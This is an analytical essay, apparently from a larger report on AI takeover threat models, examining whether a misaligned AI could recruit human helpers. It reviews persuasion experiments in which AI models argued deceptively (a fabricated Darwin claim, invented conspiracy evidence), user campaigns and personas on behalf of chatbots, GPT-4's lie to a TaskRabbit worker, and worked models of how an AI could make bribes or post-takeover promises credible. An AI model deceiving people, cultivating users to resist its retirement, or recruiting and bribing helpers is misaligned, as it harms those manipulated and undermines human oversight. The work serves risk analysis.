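When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters much more if an AI needs a helper who will still be loyal next year than if it needs somebody to do one thing straight away, such as sign a form.

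In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The researchers told Claude to focus on concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

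On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave larger amounts. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

This is the best evidence here that an AI's words can get people to give something up, but the sums were small. Participants earned about £12 an hour for taking part, so even someone who donated the whole bonus lost only five minutes' pay. The researchers call the donation "consequential but low-stakes" and say that results could differ for large or recurring donations.

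### A quiz with bad advice

In the donation experiment, people knew what they were giving up. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could talk people into choices that would cost them money without their realising it.

The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans and assigned each to be a quiz taker or a persuader. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions tested general knowledge, and others asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that the advice "may or may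 not be helpful".

Claude lied fluently. One quiz question was whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the *Beagle*. He did, but Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders who argued for the wrong answer lowered accuracy only to 62.4%, even though they could win bonuses for succeeding. Schoenegger and colleagues later found a similar result with DeepSeek v3, which reduced accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers.

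A quiz taker who knew that half the advice was deceptive, but couldn't tell which half, would have learned nothing from it and should have ignored it. Many people followed it anyway, though they became warier as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders at getting people to choose its preferred answer, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question. About 91% of the people who talked to Claude realised that it was an AI.

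The money at stake was small. Everyone received £5, and the 50 most accurate of the roughly 700 quiz takers who had a persuader each received another £10. An average quiz taker's chance of a bonus was therefore worth about 71 pence (£500 divided by 700), and a strong player's chance was worth more.

Listening to Claude also wasn't a bad policy overall. If half its advice was honest, people averaged about 69% with Claude, almost the same as without it, because their gains on the honest questions nearly made up for their losses on the deceptive ones.

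The quiz takers chose the wrong answer because they thought it would help them win £10. In the compliance condition, Claude made that choice seem worthwhile without getting anyone to knowingly sacrifice anything. The buyer did the same when she told the freight clerk that the licence was a formality, but he had a better defence than the quiz takers because he could look up whether she was right. The quiz rules barred them from searching the web.

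### Talking people into conspiracy theories

People give up quiz answers easily because few care about facts like which ship Darwin sailed on, but conspiracy theories often matter more to them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it.

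The first of their four studies used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, it raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued in favour and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for the truth gave the AI little or no advantage on average. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was almost as good at promoting the theories.

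One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the false claims were corrected in a second conversation.

That person moved unusually far, but the correction worked for others too. In the first study, it reduced belief by an average of 19.2 points, which left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. An AI gave the corrections immediately and rebutted the specific falsehoods. Somebody who has been talking privately to a misaligned AI for a week might not get a correction until after they have done what the AI wanted.

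An AI can mislead people without telling many outright lies. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the theory it was promoting by 4.6 points, partly by presenting true facts out of context. This was about a third of its effect without that instruction. In some conversations, it stopped promoting the theory and argued against it.

The fourth study tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points, because it usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. GPT-5.2's result is encouraging about the risk of people using AI to spread falsehoods, but less so about the risk from a misaligned AI, which would be deceiving people for its own purposes and might not refuse.

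Participants in the same study were also asked to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The AI did much worse at promoting conspiracies on this measure. The share of people who said they would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant at the 5% level. Conversations arguing against the theories cut the share willing to post in favour by 23.9 points.

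Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing claims that might be false, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Nobody in the study had to post anything, so if this is right, even an imagined risk of embarrassment was enough to separate what people believed from what they were willing to do.

### What did it cost people to agree?

One objection to all this evidence is that the people persuaded in these experiments had very little to lose by agreeing. Someone who changes a rating on a survey loses nothing and may not hold the new opinion very firmly. A person who helps an AI take control of a laboratory could lose their job or go to prison. The table compares what participants had to give up or risk by agreeing in each experiment.

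| Experiment | What the persuader wanted | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first three experiments | A new opinion on a UK policy | Nothing | AI moved opinions by about 13 to 14 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, fourth experiment | A donation from a £1 bonus | Up to £1, known in advance | AI raised donations by 21.3 pence |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | A wrong answer in a quiz | A smaller chance of winning £10, hidden from the quiz taker | Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 55.1% |
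| Costello and colleagues, belief ratings | More belief in a conspiracy theory | Nothing | Belief rose by up to 23.2 points |
| Costello and colleagues, mock posts | Willingness to post in favour of the theory | Imagined embarrassment | A rise of up to 8.8 percentage points, not statistically significant |

The objection is strongest against the opinion and belief ratings. They show that an AI can change what people say they think, and the changes that lasted for months suggest that participants weren't just being polite. They don't show that anyone would make a real sacrifice to act on the new opinion. The mock posts are evidence against this, since people who had become more sympathetic to a theory were often unwilling to say so in public.

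It is weaker against the donation experiment, where people knowingly gave up real money. The AI had been nearly twice as effective as professional canvassers at changing opinions, and it was over three times as effective at raising donations. But 21 pence is far less than the $10,000 that signing was expected to cost the freight clerk in the original example. Most people also already approve of giving to a children's charity. The AI had to make a good deed seem more worthwhile, which is easier than getting someone to break the rules for a stranger.

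The quiz needs a different answer, because deception can hide the stakes. If an AI convinces a technician that a dangerous sample is harmless, the real danger won't put him off, because he will judge the request by how risky it looks. High stakes still help, because a person who handles dangerous samples has more reason to check and probably has colleagues who will ask questions. None of these experiments let participants take a day to think, phone a friend and look up the facts before deciding.

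Researchers can't easily test persuasion at high stakes. Costello and colleagues used mock posts because they thought it would be unethical to get people to spread conspiracy theories online. An experiment that tried to talk employees into betraying their company would be much harder to justify. The lack of evidence that such persuasion works is partly due to a lack of experiments, and shouldn't count as proof that it would fail.

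The experiments may also understate what an AI could do with more time. In all three sets of studies, the AI talked to strangers, usually for less than an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last longer or add up. An AI that someone has relied on for months might persuade them more easily, especially if they have become emotionally attached to it. But the quiz takers grew more resistant with practice, and Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people.

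Averages can be misleading too, because an AI that needs one person's signature doesn't have to persuade the average person. In the first conspiracy study, 7% of the people who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it.

But if an AI approaches thousands of people to find someone that easy to persuade, the others may report it. Suppose one person in 1,000 would do something seriously wrong after hearing only an argument, and each person who refuses has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attempt. If the AI approaches people one at a time, it has only about a 9% chance of finding a helper before someone raises the alarm. If it could choose its targets well enough that one in 50 would agree, its chance would be about 67%. Its success would therefore depend heavily on how much it knew about people before it contacted them.

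## Do flattery and appeals to a shared cause get people to make sacrifices?

The buyer in the freight office could get the clerk to sign without telling him anything new about the crates. He may sign because she has spent weeks praising his good sense and he doesn't want to disappoint her, or out of loyalty to a medical charity where they both volunteer. In the compliance condition, flattery and appeals to a shared cause raise *v*, the worth of the act itself, by tying it to a person's self-regard, loyalties or moral aims. They don't make prosecution less likely, so the clerk would sign only if doing so became worth more than $10,000 to him.

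Flattery and appeals to a shared cause usually take longer to work than an argument, because people discount compliments from a stranger who wants something. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbot mostly formed gradually. The slower approach has an advantage, though, because the effect of one persuasive conversation fades over months, but talking to the same chatbot every evening keeps renewing it.

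### Flattering chatbots

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with its users or praises them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with humans who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. Forum users had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

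The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI 8% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

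These are effects on what people said they would do. They are also the opposite of what a flatterer seeking a sacrifice would want, because an apology is a small sacrifice and the flattery made people less willing to apologize.

It is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery, because both experiments compared an AI that took the person's side with one that found fault. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people sorry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) avoided this problem by including people who didn't talk to an AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else, and the choices had real consequences. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning.

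The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their leanings, and the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. A version told to flatter more narrowed the gap less, so flattery had some influence, but people who talked to that version still didn't move further towards their leanings than people who had no conversation.

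Extra flattery didn't make the chatbot more popular either, as participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Similarly, in the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an ordinary chatbot an average trust rating of 4.26 and a deliberately objective one 3.73, but the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from versions designed to flatter. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as people like. Some users come to dislike the flattery once they notice it. One person quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complained, "I can't trust its evaluation," although only about 1.3% of the discussions in that study raised a problem with trust.

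In all these experiments, the chatbot flattered people about what they already thought or wanted. None tested whether the resulting goodwill could get people to do something they would rather not do, which a misaligned AI would need to achieve. Flattery might still help such an AI indirectly, by making people overconfident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, and a popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident without bringing them any closer to the answer. A clerk who hears for weeks that his judgement is excellent may underestimate his chance of getting caught, which lowers *c*.

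There is less evidence about longer periods. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but loneliness may be why they used it more.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest recorded effort by users on behalf of a chatbot was for GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Within hours, people were protesting on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o.

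*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of these posts, made by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user called it their "best AI friend" and was sorry not to have said goodbye. Many were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Users of other online services have made the same complaint about unwelcome changes for years.

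OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT in two weeks, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was.

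The protests that followed were larger. Wu counted 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, peaking around the final retirement. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to release the model publicly. The #keep4o movement accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities, but its article appeared before any were due to happen. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February despite the opposition.

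Most people gave up very little for the campaign. The average account in Wu's collection posted about ten times in eight months. Users needed a subscription to keep access to GPT-4o after August 2025, and campaigners risked mockery, including from a member of OpenAI's technical staff who wrote that he hoped the model "dies soon". Many users grieved over losing GPT-4o, but they didn't choose that pain as a way of helping it.

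Even so, these small efforts changed a large company's product in less than a week. Customers have leverage over a company because they can cancel subscriptions and embarrass it in public. An AI system with no leverage of its own can therefore benefit from the leverage of people who are fond of it.

The second campaign shows how limited that benefit can be. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. But only 6,270 accounts had posted under the hashtag by the end of March, and most of the customers OpenAI wanted to keep had moved on.

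Lai traces the campaign to save GPT-4o to attachment, practical reliance and the loss of choice, and doesn't suggest that the model requested it. GPT-4o wrote its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5, but that was OpenAI's idea. The model may have encouraged some users in private, especially any who asked how they could save it, but it didn't have to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned to people can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model has no plans.

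### Posting on a chatbot's behalf

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes people who did much more for a chatbot. Lopez searched Reddit and a few other sites for users who believed they had "awakened" a persona, a stable character with its own name and interests. Most cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, and they became common in April 2025.

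According to Lopez, the user would typically introduce the persona online by posting a long manifesto it had written. Over the next few months, the user's older interests would disappear from their posts, and the persona's writing would replace their own. Many users then took on projects. They spread "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats, and made "spores", files that store a persona so that someone can recreate it elsewhere. They set up websites and discussion groups, campaigned for AI rights, and passed messages between personas, sometimes in a code the users probably couldn't read.

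The personas often combined flattery with a shared cause by giving the user a title such as "Flamebearer", where the flame was the AI's self-awareness. The title tied the user's importance to the cause and gave them a reason to keep serving it.

The post has serious weaknesses as evidence. Lopez looked through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts by hand but didn't count how many fitted the pattern. Lopez also had few transcripts of the conversations that started it, so it is hard to tell whether a persona or the user suggested a project. Many users had copied a prompt designed to produce this kind of persona. Lopez was looking for striking cases, which often involved people who used drugs heavily, had a mental illness or were already interested in mysticism. The post doesn't show how many similar people used GPT-4o without anything unusual happening.

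Lopez argues that many users arrived at the same themes independently, which would suggest that the ideas came from the AI. But users were also sharing prompts and manifestos, so some of them may have picked up the themes from other people's posts. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives much the same account, but it adds little independent support because it describes the same kind of search in almost the same words.

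Lopez also credits GPT-4o with having "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return, and wonders whether this was more than luck. The post includes no conversation in which the model asked anyone to campaign.

### Helping an AI because it seems wronged

One reader of Lopez's post thought the comparison with parasites missed the obvious explanation. If these users believed they had met a conscious being in distress, they might see their posts as humanitarian aid. The reader compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that treats the Bible as text that copies itself by infecting people, and never mentions that Christians believe it. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of the motive, but thought many users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. Another reader suspected that these users had felt important before they met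 the AI.

Sympathy could be a powerful motive because it changes how a person sees their duties. An engineer who thinks her employer is mistreating an AI may see leaking its files as a rescue, so helping seems more worthwhile and she feels less guilty about breaking the rules. The AI doesn't have to pay her, and she doesn't have to trust it to keep a promise. The freight clerk could telephone the hospital to ask whether it was expecting supplies, but the engineer has no similar way to find out whether the AI is suffering.

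She doesn't even have to be confident that the AI can suffer. Lopez estimated that people started about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between April and August 2025. If the AI in each chat had a 0.01% chance of being a person, the expected number of AI persons would be 1.58 million. Someone who accepts this calculation might think a great deal was at stake while believing that the AI is almost certainly not a person. But the calculation counts every chat as a separate possible person, and counting each model once would give a far smaller number.

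But sympathy doesn't have to lead to rule-breaking. Most of the AI-rights work that Lopez found was open and honest, and people can campaign for better treatment of prisoners without wanting to free them. *Save GPT-4o* cited a commitment by Anthropic, another AI company, to preserve its models and interview them before retirement. Such commitments might make drastic action less tempting, since they could give sympathisers some of what they want.

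### From a post to a crime

The table lists what people have reportedly done for chatbots, from the smallest sacrifice to the largest. The claim about death threats comes from *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance. It says that some users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words.

| Act | Cost to the person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
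| Posting under a hashtag | Minutes, and perhaps some mockery | Strong: Lai and Wu collected the posts |
| Paying to keep access, or building a replacement | A subscription, or hours of work | Good: OpenAI and Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Joining a street protest | A day, and showing one's face | Plans only, from PiunikaWeb |
| Spreading a persona's writing for months | Free time, old interests and perhaps reputation | Many examples but no counts, from Lopez |
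| Going without sleep and food while absorbed in a persona | Health | One person's account, in a comment on Lopez's post |
| Threatening a company's staff | Possible prosecution | An unverified claim |

The person in the fifth row set out to study personas and became absorbed in one from April to late June. He wrote that he barely ate or slept, lost weight, and published several blog posts about an impossible theory of physics. He described this as an altered mental state, so it isn't clear that he chose to give anything up.

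There is therefore reliable evidence that flattery and appeals to a shared cause lead people to give unpaid effort, but not that they lead anyone to commit a crime or lose a job. Some people may have gone that far. Lai, Wu and Lopez all studied public posts, where few people would confess to a crime. Court records or company investigations would be better places to look.

Unpaid effort can still add up. Someone who spends ten hours a week on a persona for three months, and values their time at $15 an hour, has given it nearly $2,000 worth of work. That is about a fifth of what signing was expected to cost the freight clerk. But they did the work an evening at a time, probably enjoyed much of it, and could stop whenever they liked. The clerk has to accept his whole risk at once and can't take back his signature. Human recruiters have used ideology and vanity to get spies to accept far greater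 risks than his, but we don't yet know whether a chatbot can do the same.

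## What does a bribe require?

To bribe the freight clerk, the buyer needs something he values and a way to get it to him. The clerk must be able to release the crates, and he must believe that she will pay if he signs and won't pay if he refuses. If she pays him $10,000, she can do without praise and loyalty, which may never be worth that much to him.

### Money, delivery and the right person

Bribes are usually money because almost everyone wants it, but a job for a clerk's daughter might work just as well. An AI system with no bank account could offer its own work, such as software for the clerk to sell, and deliver it in the same chat as the request. But commercial chatbots already do a lot of useful work for a small monthly fee, so the AI would have to offer something they can't or won't do.

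Delivering money is harder, partly because a payment can leave a trail. If a bank transfer from a stranger raises the clerk's chance of losing $200,000 from 5% to 6%, the bribe has to cover a gap of $10,000 instead of $8,000. Cash is harder to trace, but an AI would need a person to hand it over.

The buyer must also choose someone with the power to do what she wants. The warehouse porter might sign the form for $500, but his signature wouldn't release anything. Approaching the wrong person is also risky, since he might report her.

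### Why would the clerk expect to be paid?

Once the clerk has signed, the buyer has her crates and would save money by disappearing without paying him. If the clerk puts *b*, the probability that she pays, at 0.9 for a $10,000 bribe, the offer adds $9,000 to the compliance condition, which is enough to close the $8,000 gap. If he puts *b* at only 0.3 for a $20,000 bribe, the offer adds only $6,000 and he refuses.

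She could make up for his distrust by offering more, but only up to a point. If *b* is 0.3, she would have to promise more than $26,667. A stranger who offers that much for one signature may look like a fraud or an undercover police officer, which would lower *b* further.

If she pays him the whole $10,000 in advance, he has it whether or not he signs, so *b* is zero and the money gives him no reason to sign. He may still sign because he feels obliged to her or is afraid of her. The table compares several ways of paying, with invented figures for how much he trusts each one.

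| Offer | What it adds to the case for signing | Does it close the $8,000 gap? |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 afterwards, *b* at 0.9 | $9,000 | Yes |
| $20,000 afterwards, *b* at 0.3 | $6,000 | No |
| $10,000 in advance | 0 | No |
| $5,000 in advance and $15,000 afterwards, *b* for the second part at 0.6 | $9,000 | Yes |
| $10,000 held by a third party until he signs, *b* at 0.95 | $9,500 | Yes |

In the fourth row, the first $5,000 shows the clerk that the buyer has money and is willing to part with it, so he is more confident that she will pay the remaining $15,000. She loses the $5,000 if he cheats her.

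In escrow, a third party holds the money, which protects both the clerk and the buyer because the buyer can't withdraw it and the clerk can't collect it without signing. Escrow is common in house sales, but a respectable law firm won't hold a bribe and no court will enforce one. The clerk and the buyer would need to find a middleman they both trusted, who would then know about the crime.

A reputation for paying can replace these arrangements if the buyer bribes people regularly and wants to continue, because cheating one clerk could lead the next to refuse. But people who take bribes rarely tell others about it, so a buyer who has always paid may struggle to prove it.

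### A share of the ransom

A briber with very little money can offer a share of what the crime will bring in. In July 2025, a stranger messaged Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, and offered him 15% of any ransom payment if he let criminals into his work computer. In *You'll never need to work again*, Tidy describes consulting a senior editor and then playing along. The stranger, who claimed to recruit for a ransomware gang called Medusa, raised the offer to 25% and said the ransom could be in the tens of millions.

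Tidy would get a quarter of a $20 million ransom, or $5 million, only if the attack worked, the BBC paid, and the gang kept its word. If he thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the attack would work and the BBC would pay, and a one-in-ten chance that the gang would then keep its word, the offer would be worth $50,000 to him.

Tidy asked how he could trust the gang. The recruiter named two companies where insiders had supposedly made similar deals, and sent a link to the gang's site. He then offered a "trust payment" of 0.5 bitcoin, worth about $55,000, which the gang would deposit through a criminal forum. Tidy would get at least that much for handing over his login details. On the invented odds above, this deposit was worth slightly more in expectation than the promised millions. The gang's first offer needed no money, but it ended up promising cash to make that offer believable.

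The gang also wrongly assumed that Tidy had high-level access to the BBC's systems. When he stalled, it bombarded his phone with login requests, hoping he would accept one. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access as a precaution.

The case shows how criminals try to make a bribe credible, but it gives little evidence of how well they succeed, because Tidy was never going to accept. The recruiter told Tidy he would "be surprised at the number of employees who would provide us access", but a recruiter has reason to say that whether or not it is true.

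### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Some successful bribes cost very little. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) showed that an outsider can sometimes control a committee's vote at no cost if she can "reward decisive votes differently". An earlier version of the paper (Dal Bó 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who share ownership of a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it in houses. The sale needs two of the three votes, and all three neighbours oppose it.

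Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $10,000. The developer promises each $1 for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows how one neighbour would fare.

| How the other two vote | If the neighbour votes yes | If the neighbour votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | The sale fails: +$1 | The sale fails: 0 |
| One yes, one no | The sale passes: −$10,000 + $10,000 + $1 = +$1 | The sale fails: 0 |
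| Both yes | The sale passes: −$10,000 + $1 = −$9,999 | The sale passes: −$10,000 |

Voting yes is $1 better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. With three votes in favour, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays $3 for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. Talking beforehand doesn't help them, because each would still gain $1 by breaking a promise to vote no. They would need an enforceable contract, or a rule requiring unanimity, which would make every vote decisive.

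The developer spends almost nothing, but the neighbours have to believe she would pay the $10,000 if she owed it. Dal Bó assumes that they do, and suggests that a company that deals with legislatures for decades might keep its promises in order to protect its reputation. A stranger making her first offer has no record of keeping promises. If a neighbour thinks there is only a 50% chance of getting the $10,000, he will vote no when he expects to be decisive. The developer could promise $20,000 instead, since she doesn't expect to pay it, but that may be harder to believe.

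A briber who faces a rival may also need a large fund, even if she never spends most of it. *Vote Buying*, an early draft by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004), studies two parties that both buy votes. When voters care only about the result, the party with the larger budget wins and spends almost nothing.

This method works much less well on people who mind taking part, whatever the outcome. Suppose releasing the freight shipment took signatures from two of three clerks, and each clerk faced the original gap of $8,000. A clerk who signs risks prosecution whether or not that signature is decisive, so the buyer would have to pay two clerks more than $8,000 each. In Dal Bó's model too, the free method fails when voting as the buyer wants brings its own penalty, such as guilt or losing the next election. The method therefore works better for a lawful vote that members can cast without much shame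 than for a crime.

Convincing people that the result is already settled can make them cheaper to bribe. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this may feel that her own vote makes no difference and accept a smaller bribe.

### Rewards after a takeover

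In Karnofsky's story, AIs promise human allies good treatment once AIs are in charge. Like an insider's share of a ransom, the reward would come out of the proceeds, but the promise is less credible. A ransomware gang has some reason to pay its insider because it may want to recruit another next year. An AI that has won permanent control needs no more recruits, and nobody could force it to keep its promise.

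The recruit also has to believe that an AI ruthless enough to seize power would still reward its helpers by treating them better than everyone else.

Suppose she again gives the AI a 5% chance of winning. If it wins, she thinks she has a 20% chance of a $1 million reward if she helped and a 15% chance if she refused. Then *b* is 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.15), or 0.0025, so the promise is worth $2,500 to her, compared with $50,000 when she trusted the AI completely.

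The AI could promise her a billion dollars instead, which at the same odds would have an expected value of $2.5 million. But an AI that doesn't intend to pay can promise any sum, so she has little reason to believe the larger offer. Most people also wouldn't value a billion dollars a thousand times as much as a million.

Someone might believe the promise anyway because the AI had kept its word before. This is useful evidence, though an AI that planned to cheat at the end would also have good reason to keep its small promises first. If those promises were for money, the AI would have needed money to build its record. A person who has talked to an AI every night for months may instead trust its character. In that case, persuasion has convinced the person that the AI will keep its promise, whereas an ordinary briber would have to pay a deposit to do so.

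The AI might do better by convincing her that it will win whatever she does. If she put its chance of winning at 90% instead of 5%, the $1 million promise would be worth $45,000 to her instead of $2,500. Like Hoffa's jurors, she might also feel less guilty about helping, since she would think the outcome was already decided. She would still need a reason to expect the AI to be grateful after it won.

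### Hiring people who don't know the purpose

An AI may be able to get a lot of help without bribing anyone, by paying people for ordinary work. The pay only has to be worth their time, whereas a bribe has to outweigh the risk and guilt of breaking a duty. For example, a driver who is paid $60 to collect some crates doesn't need to know what is in them or who wants them.

The best-known example is a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 by ARC Evals, a group that tested AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers told GPT-4 to hire somebody to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They gave it a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 offered $20, and a worker set up the account within minutes.

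GPT-4 then encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in, and planned to pass it to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, then asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and he solved the next one too. That CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 tried to submit his answer.

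GPT-4 had already hired the TaskRabbit worker and got the account it wanted before it told him its famous lie. He gave most of his help because he was paid, and the lie kept him from having second thoughts about the last part. The researchers supplied the money and the TaskRabbit account, and one of them had to carry out GPT-4's browser commands by hand.

Since then, businesses have started to build this kind of hiring into their products. In February 2026, RentAHuman opened as a marketplace where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can hire people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count.

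*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the site's job listings in its first weeks. About a third came through software connections instead of the website, though a human may have been behind some of those. The median price was $25 per worker. In one listing, an AI agent asked for someone to meet a man in Barcelona at an exact time and hand him an item, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) identifies as a cold Pepsi.

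Workers on the site saw a description of the task but not its larger purpose. They also could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing that came through software. Some listings openly asked for dishonest work. One offered $60 an hour to someone who would pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related listing from the same poster attracted 72 applications.

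RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, which should help workers trust an employer they know nothing about. But escrow protects a worker only after the employer has agreed to the deal. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot as proof, but never got paid because the poster never formally accepted the application.

An employer who can't visit also needs proof that the work happened. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 tasks listed at the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. About 37% included a request for a photograph, and 31% a request for evidence of the worker's identity. A courier may not mind providing such proof, but someone taking a bribe would be creating evidence against himself.

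AI systems may get less done this way than the listings suggest. Only 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings carried a label saying that an agent or bot had posted them, and those 72 came from 20 names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers had filled at most a few per cent of the advertised places, so many buyers may have got nothing.

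The hiring is more clearly real at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The company Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop with a three-year lease, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The workers can rely on a company with legal duties to pay them, so they don't have to trust an AI to do it.

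Krook argues that payment gives AI agents an "added advantage" over chatbots, which can only persuade. An agent can pay people for ordinary errands that together make up a crime, without telling any of them the whole plan. If it needs someone to take part knowingly, it can fall back on persuasion. In Krook's account the money comes from a human, because the user must first give the agent card details or a login.

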